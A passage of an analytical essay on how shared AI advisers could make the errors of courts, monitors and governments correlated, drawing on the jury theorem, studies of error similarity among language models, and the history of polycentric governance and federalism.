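The jury theorem requires voters' errors to be independent. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, showed that voters can meet this condition even when they share an opinion leader, which many writers had assumed was impossible. In his example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader on 60 per cent of questions. Each voter is also right 60 per cent of the time, and both are right together 36 per cent of the time, exactly as two independent voters would be (0.6 × 0.6).

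Complete loyalty to a leader who sometimes errs destroys independence, but partial loyalty need not if followers "add some wisdom" of their own. When the leader and the voters are each right more than half the time, Estlund's condition is that each voter is right at least as often as the voter agrees with the leader. This is equivalent to requiring each voter to reject at least half of the leader's mistakes.

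The fifty jurisdictions fall far short of that, since each has only a 16 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.8) of escaping one of the adviser's mistakes. If every jurisdiction instead checked all the advice, rejecting half of the mistakes and wrongly rejecting 4 per cent of the good advice, Estlund's condition would be met. But if the jurisdictions checked separately, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.17, and the fifty would be equivalent to about 5.4 independent deciders, up from 2.4. Estlund's two voters reach full independence only because he chose the probabilities so that, when the leader is right, they agree with each other less often than they would by chance, and real officials have no reason to behave like that.

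The correlation remains because the adviser's answer influences every jurisdiction. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions*, studied such common causes in general. Some, such as fingerprints, carry information about the truth, while others, such as sunny weather that puts a jury in a forgiving mood, do not. A shared model's answer is partly informative, because it draws on real legal knowledge, but it also reflects whatever its developer happened to choose in post-training.

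If the deciders don't influence one another directly, their opinions are independent conditional on all their common causes. But when the model's draft is wrong and persuasive, fifty judges may be independent in this sense and each still be more likely to accept the draft than to reject it. By the jury theorem, adding more judges then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A question's difficulty can also cause shared errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, which tested 18 AI models from six families. They estimated how often each model should fail on questions of a given difficulty, then counted how often pairs failed together beyond what those rates predicted. They gave the most weight to joint failures on easy questions, because difficulty cannot explain them. Some pairs failed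 together significantly more often than expected. The same method would work for courts if anyone had a large set of past cases with agreed right answers, but no such set exists for contested moral questions.

### A judge who checks and a judge who signs

Two judges receive drafts from the same model, which is right 95 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The odds that a given draft is right are therefore 19 to 1 before either judge acts.

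The first judge signs every draft, whether it is right or wrong, so the signature leaves the odds at 19 to 1. The odds would stay the same if fifty such judges signed.

The second judge checks each draft, approves 96 per cent of the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. A right draft is therefore 0.96/0.5, or 1.92, times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. Approval raises the odds that a draft is right from 19 to 1 to about 36 to 1, so the chance that it is wrong falls from 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

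A third judge, who never sees the draft, is right only 80 per cent of the time. If this judge reaches the same answer as the model, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4, to 76 to 1, and the chance of error falls to 1.3 per cent. The checking judge is more accurate but provides weaker confirmation, and would have to catch 76 per cent of the model's mistakes to match the third judge.

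However, courts have a reason to prefer the judge who signs every draft. Checking catches errors in 2.5 per cent of all cases but wrongly rejects good drafts in 3.8 per cent. If every rejection led to the opposite ruling, the careful judge would be wrong in 6.3 per cent of cases, and the judge who signs every draft in only 5 per cent. Ranking judges by error rate would then put the careful judge second to last. Careful checking does better if a rejection leads to further argument or a second look by a colleague, because many of the wrongly rejected drafts will then survive.

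The benefit of adding checkers depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. If each judge independently has a 50% chance of noticing each mistake, ten approvals are very strong evidence that there is none. But suppose half of the mistakes are obvious to any trained lawyer and the other half convince all of them. Each judge still catches half, and approvals after the first add no evidence.

When an AI model drafts a court's rulings, an observer cannot tell from a published ruling whether the judge checked the draft or merely signed it. A record of how often the judges departed from the drafts would help only if it also showed which drafts they rejected. A judge who rejected one draft in twenty at random would look independent but would catch, on average, only one mistake in twenty.

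## How alike the judgments of AI models are

The fifty jurisdictions in the earlier example all consulted the same adviser. Real governments can choose among several companies' models, so Ohio could buy from one company and Texas from another. This would reduce shared errors only if the companies' models made different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do, using exams, forecasts, moral dilemmas and contracts. Most of the results suggest that using different suppliers does little to make the judgments independent, although several of the measurements are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

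### Counting only the mistakes

Good models, like good judges, agree mostly by being right, so raw agreement says little about a common bias. If each of two models answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a formula that removes this expected overlap:

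(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap here means the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the two models overlap on 94 per cent of questions instead of the expected 82, the formula gives 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. For two equally accurate models, this equals the correlation ρ in the formula for the effective number. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect the probability each model gave to each option.

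A simpler method is to take only the questions that both models got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. The questions must have at least three options, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always identical.

Both methods also need an answer key, and a mistake in the key looks like a mistake that the models share. This matters most for the best models, which make few errors of their own. Suppose two models are each right 97 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, and both take a two-option test on which 5 per cent of the official answers are wrong. Each will score about 92 per cent, and their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.59, caused entirely by the mistakes in the key.

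### Exams, preferences and forecasts

Kim and colleagues gathered answers from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice exams. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. A leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

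Some of this excess comes from the questions. Exam writers often include one tempting wrong answer, and two students who had never met could both fall for it. Such answers might also explain part of the study's most worrying result, that more accurate models had more similar errors, since the best models fail mainly on the trickiest questions. When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same maker raised this rate by only 2 points.

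The agreement between one pair of models is hard to explain by tricky questions. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A state that bought both for the sake of diversity would have received nearly the same advice from each.

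More recent models seem no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Adjusting for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did on the same pairs, barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

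The answer key is a bigger problem for this result, because it is partly a matter of opinion which of two answers is better. If one label in twenty were wrong, that alone could produce a correlation this large. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the three models matched the key only 71 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. With that much disagreement, some of the "errors" were probably reasonable judgments that the people who wrote the key did not share.

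Forecasting avoids the problem, because an event either happens or it doesn't. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models of the 2024 generation, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of a "yes" on each of 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs. The correlations stayed about as high after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models work as a single oracle with some noise added.

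The average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors is compatible with almost no shared bias, because the outcome is itself part of every forecaster's error. If two people wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, since both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

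### One model, one supplier, several suppliers

"Similar" can mean that one model repeats itself, that one company's models resemble each other, or that the whole industry's do. Repetition within one model is the strongest of these, as with the ten copies of a small model whose forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.70. Hossain and colleagues measured several other kinds of pair on the task of picking the better answer:

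| Pair of models | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| One small model, fine-tuned twice with different random seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Different small models | 0.24 |
| Leading models from one company (Google) | 0.40 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| A leading model and a small one | 0.07 |

Using a different model helped among small models, but switching to another company's model made no difference among leading ones. Only one pairing, a leading model with a small, freely downloadable one, had nearly unrelated errors, and the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A state could therefore have an adviser that errs independently of its neighbours' advisers, but it would be a much worse adviser.

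Officials also ask models for ideas, which can't be scored as right or wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of a set of open-ended requests 50 times, then picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. If each model's answers were unlike those of the others, all 50 would come from a single model, but on average they came from about eight.

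Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which makes almost any two answers to the same request look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. Neither study compared the models with people doing the same task. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, but many people would do the same.

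### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers compare models' judgments with people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and strangers judge whether they behaved acceptably. Each dilemma had an average of about 32 human verdicts, and each model judged it as many times as people had. The models agreed with people when human verdicts were nearly unanimous, but when people split about evenly, the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable", and their share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 30 percentage points or more.

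Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons given into 60 moral values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, whereas people's ten most common made up 35.2 per cent. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, but the models' reasons left out most of the less common considerations, such as child welfare, that some people raise.

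Part of this gap is unsurprising because the study compares 32 answers from one model with answers from 32 different people. Mixing the ten models reduced the average gap between the human and model shares only slightly, from 25 points for the best single models to 22. Prompts that assigned a model values sampled from people's own answers helped far more, improving the match by 64 per cent. So models can express a wider range of moral views, but an official who simply asks for advice will get the narrower range.

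If a dilemma divides a country, states that judge it separately will probably divide too, but if every state asks a model first, most of them may start out on the same side. The data don't show which side is right, and an even split among people is not itself an error.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, examined whether models that reach the same verdicts as people have the same reasons for them. They had three people judge each of 500 short moral cases and choose reasons from a fixed list, and gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Each model matched the majority human verdict 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The models agreed with one another on 91 per cent of verdicts, only slightly more than the 88 per cent agreement among the human judges.

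The models' reasons were much more alike than people's. In cases of everyday wrongdoing, the overlap between the principles that two models cited averaged 0.69, on a scale where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.42 for two people and 0.35 for a person and a model. In one case someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers that the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. In cases about duties and excuses, people cited keeping promises more than any other principle, and the models cited it far less.

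The models' verdicts match people's on familiar cases, where several principles support the same verdict. In a new kind of case, such as a broken promise that harms and insults nobody, those principles can conflict, and the models might then all disagree with most people in the same way. This is a guess based on stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts. The human judges also all had a Central European background.

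*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few families, such as care and loyalty. From a small sample, it reported that suppliers differed systematically in the weight their models gave to each family, and that larger and more capable models departed further from the human baseline at every major supplier. Two states with different suppliers may therefore get models with different moral leanings, but there is no reason to expect either state's model to match the leanings of its citizens.

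### Reasonable conduct and missing contract terms

Much of law depends on what is "reasonable", which a judge or jury must decide case by case. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked about 250 people and 26 models from six companies to name the reasonable amount in 25 legal situations. On most questions, the models' typical answer was within the range of the human answers. But the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, nearly every model answered 24 hours, which turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule.

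The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies. The median answer for how long the government may hold an immigrant before deportation was 90 days among the models and 10 days among people. For the time allowed before a criminal trial, the models' answer was 12 weeks and people's was 6. For how long an employer may bar a former worker from joining competitors, the models' answer was 12 months and people's was 6.

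Some of these numbers come from current law. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and a number of states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice before entering. Repeating the current rule is a sensible answer to a question about what the law is. But a judge who asks whether a practice is reasonable may want to know whether the rule itself is a mistake, and an answer that repeats the rule assumes that it isn't.

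The detention question also shows why variety among advisers may not help. The models' answers were more spread out than people's, but a randomly chosen model answer gave a longer period than a randomly chosen person's 94 per cent of the time. Fifty courts consulting these models could receive many different numbers, almost all of them too high by the public's standards.

Legal questions rarely have a known correct answer, but the text of a contract can supply one. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked models and people to choose the outcome from four options. Six leading models were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for practising lawyers and judges and 55 per cent for members of the public.

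Arbel and Hoffman then repeated the test with only models on 119 recent contracts. The models were right 87 per cent of the time, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.36 to 0.75. All six models missed the same five contracts. If their errors had been unrelated and every contract equally hard, the chance of all six missing a given contract would have been about four in a million. On two of the five, all six chose the same wrong option.

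In each of those five contracts, the hidden clause reversed the usual commercial or legal arrangement. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner. Across all 119 contracts, the models were right 94 per cent of the time when the clause followed the usual arrangement and 60 per cent when it departed from it. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the comparison as only suggestive.

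If the same pattern holds for statutes, states would find it harder to learn from each other's laws. Other states can learn from a state with an unusual law, but that is the law models would most often misread as the common version. Judges in that state who relied on a model could gradually erase the difference without any legislator voting to end it.

### Why the models err alike

The simplest explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same text. Several well-known models were trained on Wikipedia and subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training pairs of small models on datasets with controlled amounts of overlap. Models whose data overlapped more had more similar internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers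 into which a model turns its inputs. Training models on more similar tasks had the same effect, and overlap in both data and tasks had the largest effect. The experiments used image classifiers and tiny text generators, and models with similar representations do not necessarily make the same mistakes.

Post-training may also make models alike. Part of it relies on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the answers they like, so companies with similar ideas of a helpful answer may end up with similar models. Begin and colleagues, who measured the ten copies mentioned above, attribute the similarity to this kind of training in the title of their paper. In a small test by Hossain and colleagues, training three small models on preferences slightly lowered the average correlation of their errors, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the training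 lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, far too little to rule out an effect from the process that a large company uses.

Models also make more similar errors when they share components. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same base architecture. Nearly all language models are transformers, so even models with no components in common usually have the same general design.

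None of these explanations fully accounts for why similarity rises with ability, as both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. Perhaps models that are able enough all get the ordinary questions right and get the same hard ones wrong. The cause matters in practice. If the shared errors come from the text that all the models learn from, Texas gains little by changing supplier. If they come from human feedback, a company could train a model to judge differently, and a state could buy it.

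AI models may have learned some of their errors from people. Spiro compared the models' forecasting bias with that of Metaculus users in five subject areas, using questions settled before ChatGPT appeared. The biases had a correlation of 0.87, and both the users and the models overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points. Five data points are weak evidence, but if models did learn their biases from people, a model that many officials consult may introduce few new errors and instead spread an old one to the minority of officials who would have avoided it.

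### From the model's error to the official's

A model's mistake becomes a court's mistake only if the judge accepts it. The 80 per cent adoption rate in the fifty-jurisdiction example was an assumption, and there is little direct evidence about real deciders. Spiro looked for some on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Spiro checked whether the users' combined forecast had moved, between just before November 2022 and just after 1 February 2023, toward what the three models later predicted.

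The users' forecasts had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts that become more accurate also move closer to those of any model that is often right. After allowing for how each question turned out, Spiro estimated that the users had moved 2.3 per cent of the distance to the models' forecasts, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.3 per cent. The models may therefore have had no influence or a modest one. A study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The users' forecasts also did not bunch together more after the launch.

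The test is weaker still because none of the three models existed in February 2023. The users could have consulted only the first version of ChatGPT, which had been out for two months. Metaculus users are also among the people least likely to defer to a model. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. Spiro suggests a randomised trial that gives AI advice to only some forecasters, and the same design would work with judges reading practice cases.

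The forecasters had a better record than the models and so had little reason to follow them. Judges have more reason to do so, because the models beat the lawyers by 29 percentage points in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment. A judge who knows this has good reason to trust a model's reading of an ordinary contract, but no easy way to recognise the one contract in twenty-four that all six models got wrong.

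## Polycentric governance: overlapping authorities and mutual monitoring

A judge who has accepted a model's misreading of an unusual contract is unlikely to discover the mistake alone. Someone else has to notice it and have the power to act. In a polycentric order, the bodies that share a problem have reasons to monitor one another.

### From Polanyi to the Ostroms

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, credits the word to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who used it in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi contrasted two ways of organising a large task: a directed order, in which a superior tells subordinates what to do, and a polycentric order, in which people act independently and adjust to what others are doing, within rules that bind them all. Markets work in the polycentric way, and Polanyi thought courts did too.

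Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) quotes Polanyi's method of solving problems too complex to calculate exactly by dealing with "one centre at a time while supposing the others to be fixed". A common law judge does roughly this, taking other judges' decisions as given and fitting one new ruling to them. The law stays fairly consistent although nobody planned it. But the judge inherits any mistakes in the earlier rulings, so mutual adjustment can spread errors as well as correct them.

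Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea to American cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Reformers of the time saw the typical urban area, with its dozens of towns and special districts, as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge everything into one large government, which the article nicknamed "Gargantua". The article's alternative was a political system with many centres of decision-making that are "formally independent of each other". Such a system would work well if each unit was about the right size for the problem it handled, units cooperated where they could all gain, and there was some way to settle their disputes.

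Vincent Ostrom later admitted that the 1961 article had neglected Polanyi's "general system of rules". The 1972 paper therefore defines a polycentric political system as one in which no single office has the final monopoly on legitimate force, so that those who govern must also obey the law.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage fisheries, forests and water. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists features of the arrangements that lasted. In most of them, the users monitor one another or hire monitors who answer to them, and in the larger ones, small groups are part of bigger ones. In some irrigation systems, for example, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, but the next farmer is already waiting, so they keep watch on each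 other without needing to be paid for it.

### How overlap limits error

Suppose a town's police stop out-of-town drivers on thin pretexts and fine them. In the United States, the county sheriff, the state attorney general, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the federal courts may all have some authority over what the town does. If the sheriff is friends with the police chief and ignores the problem, the attorney general can still act, and may be glad to show that the sheriff did nothing. A driver who gets nowhere with one office can take the complaint to another. Residents who dislike how the town is run can move to the next one, a form of pressure on local governments that Tiebout described in 1956.

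The tiers also limit how far mistakes spread. A bad choice of patrol routes affects one town, much as a failed policy experiment affects one state. The state, however, sets the rules on fines for all its towns.

The political scientist Martin Landau defended such overlap, which administrators have often regarded as waste, in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with a flight on which the rudder failed and the pilot used other features of the aircraft to land safely. Landau called the airliner "a very redundant system" and thought its redundancy made it reliable.

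Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) recounts that Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system can be far more reliable than any of its parts. If inspectors err independently and each misses a tenth of all violations, each additional inspector costs the same and cuts the number of missed violations by nine-tenths.

Landau also argued that in an organisation with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). In a recent example, the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch, according to Acquisition Talk, and did not learn that a launch could cost less than $100 million until a second company, SpaceX, built its own rocket.

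The argument holds only if, as Landau stated, the duplicates can fail separately. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta, and all four of its engines stopped. They restarted after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. Four engines protect a plane well against a fault in one engine but hardly at all against ash. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no amount of redundancy can make total failure less likely than the common cause itself.

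Unlike engines, agencies also decide how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that have their own policy goals and choose their own effort. Each may leave the job to the others, so that several achieve less than one would. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, points out that a federation's safeguards can punish too often as well as too seldom, and that too much punishment makes the members resent the federation.

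### Small police departments and large ones

In the 1960s and 1970s, national commissions recommended that American cities merge their small police departments into large ones. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tested that advice. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks 1977) describes how they matched small independent towns with city neighbourhoods that had similar housing, incomes, ages and racial make-up, so that the main remaining difference was the police department. They surveyed the residents because departments keep crime records in different ways and sometimes change their practices when they know the records are being used to judge them.

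The first study, in 1970, compared three towns on the edge of Indianapolis with the city neighbourhoods next to them. The towns' police departments had 18 to 25 officers each, while the city's had more than 1,100. The small departments did at least as well on every measure. Residents of the city neighbourhoods were more often victims of crime and reported slower responses and less follow-up. But the towns spent more on policing, about $12.76 a person against an estimated $10.72 in the city neighbourhoods, so the study didn't show which was more efficient.

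Colleagues in Grand Rapids and Nashville repeated the comparison and found the same pattern. They also ruled out the possibility that small departments earn goodwill by being lenient with local people, since police stopped residents at almost the same rate in each matched pair.

All of these areas were white and middle-class. Ostrom and Whitaker (1974), in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor Black villages near Chicago, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police. Part-time officers earned $1.60 an hour, and one lieutenant patrolled in his own car to save the department money. The Chicago police were among the best trained in the country and spent more than 14 times as much on each neighbourhood. About 500 residents answered the survey.

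| Share of respondents who said that | Two villages | Three Chicago neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| they had not been victims of crime in the past year | 75% | 74% |
| local police look out for the average citizen | 56% | 36% |
| local police treat everyone equally under the law | 46% | 18% |
| local police do not take bribes | 37% | 21% |
| people can get redress if the police mistreat them | 67% | 66% |

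The villagers trusted their police more and were no less safe, at a fourteenth of the cost. This is good evidence against the reformers' claim that bigger departments give better service. If every metropolitan area had already taken the commissions' advice, the researchers would have had no small departments to compare with large ones, and the claim would have been much harder to refute.

The studies offer less evidence on whether small departments commit fewer wrongs. The closest question was about redress, and the villages and city neighbourhoods did equally well on it. In a larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis, Whitaker and colleagues asked whether residents knew anyone the police had mistreated. The largest departments did best, with 7 of their 11 neighbourhoods better than average, compared with 4 of 9 for the smallest departments. With so few neighbourhoods, the gap could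 easily be chance, but it runs opposite to most of the other results.

The surveys also left out people who were only passing through. One of the two Black villages had long been known as a speed trap, and until shortly before the study, traffic fines had paid for most of its police department. Residents might reasonably have rated the department highly, but the drivers who paid the fines could not vote in the village.

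Most importantly, the researchers compared small departments with large ones, not overlapping authorities with a single authority. The Indiana group surveyed 80 metropolitan areas and found that two departments seldom provided the same service to the same people. Nobody tested whether one department caught another's mistakes. In *Metropolitan Service Delivery Structure and Police Performance*, Parks (1982) did measure how the structure of a whole area's policing affected its efficiency, but only by counting crimes that ended in an arrest and patrol cars on the street. Parks called leaving out equity and responsiveness "uncomfortable" but argued that an efficient department could spend its savings on them.

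Several tiers of government can also interfere with one another. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) credits the Indiana studies with strengthening the case for community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. It then reports that community policing was mostly ineffective when departments across the country adopted it, and attributes this to manoeuvring between federal, state and local police.

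### Local autonomy and local wrongs

*Federalism and Public Choice* reports that the political scientist William Riker ridiculed the view that federalism is good because it keeps government close to the people. His more serious charge, in a 1964 book on federalism, was that its main beneficiaries in American history had been Southern whites, whom it left free to oppress Black people, first under slavery and then under segregation. He concluded that an American who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism.

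The history of segregation is hard to reconcile with the hopeful account of overlapping authorities. When the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, 17 states required it and most of the others ran their schools without it, so people in Mississippi could compare their state with Massachusetts. But the people the laws harmed could not change them, because the same states had taken away their votes. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

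About six million Black Southerners left the South between 1910 and 1970. Leaving helped many of them, but it didn't end segregation for those who stayed. Their choices were also narrower than Tiebout's theory assumes. Ostrom and Whitaker noted that white residents who disliked their city's services could move to a suburb, but most suburbs excluded Black families.

Supporters of polycentric government answer that local autonomy was always meant to be combined with a higher tier of government that enforces minimum rights everywhere and otherwise leaves states and towns free to differ. This fits the "general system of rules" that Vincent Ostrom thought he had neglected. Federal enforcement also eventually worked in Mississippi, where the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent in roughly two years after federal officials began registering voters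 under the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

Such correction can be very slow, however. The Constitution had promised equal protection since 1868, but in 1896 the Supreme Court, the body best placed to enforce that promise, approved segregation. It did not reject segregated schools until 1954. In 1927 it also upheld the compulsory sterilization laws that many states had passed. Southern states resisted the 1954 ruling so effectively that ten years later fewer than 3 in 100 Black children in the former Confederacy went to school with white children.

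A higher tier can also be the source of the wrong. In 1850 Congress required free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and several Northern states passed laws to obstruct it. A single national government with no states beneath it would have faced less resistance. Riker's conclusion is too simple, because autonomy protected abolitionist legislatures as well as segregationist ones. A floor of rights protects people only when the higher tier disagrees with the states it supervises. By the 1950s the federal government had some reason to disagree with the Southern states, partly because many Black Southerners had moved north, where they could vote.

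### Monitors with the same adviser

If the police chief of the speed-trap town, the county sheriff, the state auditor and the federal investigator all consulted the same AI model, their legal powers would not change. The FBI could still open a case, and a resident could still move away, although moving would help only if the next town did things differently.

Their monitoring changes, because monitors have limited time and must decide what to look for. The auditor asks the model for the warning signs of police misconduct and gets a sensible list: unexplained injuries, missing evidence, officers with many complaints. If the model treats heavy fines on passing drivers as ordinary traffic enforcement, the list omits the fines. The sheriff and the federal investigator get much the same list. The police chief has already asked the model whether the fines were proper, and it said they were.

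This can happen even while every monitor improves. Suppose that three monitors each miss 30 per cent of abuses, independently of one another, so that 2.7 per cent of abuses escape all three. They then start using the model's list, which omits a kind of abuse that makes up a tenth of the total. Each monitor now misses every abuse of that kind but only 10 per cent of the others, still independently. Each monitor's own failure rate falls from 30 per cent to 19, but the share that all three miss rises to about 10.1 per cent. Adding a fourth monitor with the same list would barely reduce that share.

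The effect should be weakest where people can see the wrong themselves and have a stake in stopping it. A farmer waiting for water can see without an adviser that the neighbour's gate is still open. A driver who has paid an unfair fine can complain regardless of what is on the auditor's list, though an agency with ten thousand complaints may well use the model to decide which to read first.

The effect should be strongest for wrongs that officials at every level regard as normal, which are also the wrongs a federation most needs its higher tier to correct. The federal government could act against segregation once enough federal judges, legislators and voters saw it differently from the Southern state governments. If federal officials had taken their moral advice from the same source as Mississippi's officials, they would have had the same power to intervene but might have seen no reason to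 use it.

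## States as laboratories of democracy

Federal enforcement ended segregation only after Washington had come to disagree with the South. States can also correct themselves without a federal order, by copying a neighbour whose law works better. The best-known description of that process comes from Justice Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932).

### The ice plant in Oklahoma

In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a licence to make and sell ice, and a state commission could refuse one if the existing supply was adequate. Liebmann built a plant without a licence, and the New State Ice Company, which was licensed, sued to stop him. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law as an unjustified interference with lawful business. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that one "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" if its people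 wished, trying out new social and economic policies without endangering the other states.

Gardner (1996), in *The "States-as-Laboratories" Metaphor in State Constitutional Law*, argues that Brandeis meant less by the metaphor than later admirers suppose. The country was in the Depression, nobody knew whether limiting competition would help, and Brandeis wanted judges to let both state and national governments find out. Gardner reads the line about a single state as a last plea to the majority to spare at least the states, which could harm only themselves, if it must forbid such policies. The majority answered that a state may not suspend essential liberties for an experiment. Five years earlier, Brandeis had voted to let Virginia sterilize people by force.

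In the laboratory metaphor, a federation catches errors in four steps. States choose different policies, someone measures the results, other states learn from the measurements, and good policies spread while bad ones stay where they began.

### Measuring what a law did

Brandeis wrote that ice service in Oklahoma had improved materially since 1925. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the law from everything else that changed. According to one of his own footnotes, the average household electric refrigerator cost $425 in 1925 and $245 in 1931. That drop gave ice companies everywhere a new reason to please their customers.

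Economists often deal with this problem by using a *difference-in-differences* comparison. Suppose that the price of a hundred pounds of ice moved as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma (passed the law) | 70 cents | 55 cents | −15 |
| Kansas (did not) | 60 cents | 50 cents | −10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −5 |

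Kansas had no such law, and the price of ice there still fell by 10 cents. If Oklahoma's price would have fallen by the same amount without the law, the law accounts for the other 5 cents. It doesn't matter that ice was always more expensive in Oklahoma, because the method compares price changes, not price levels.

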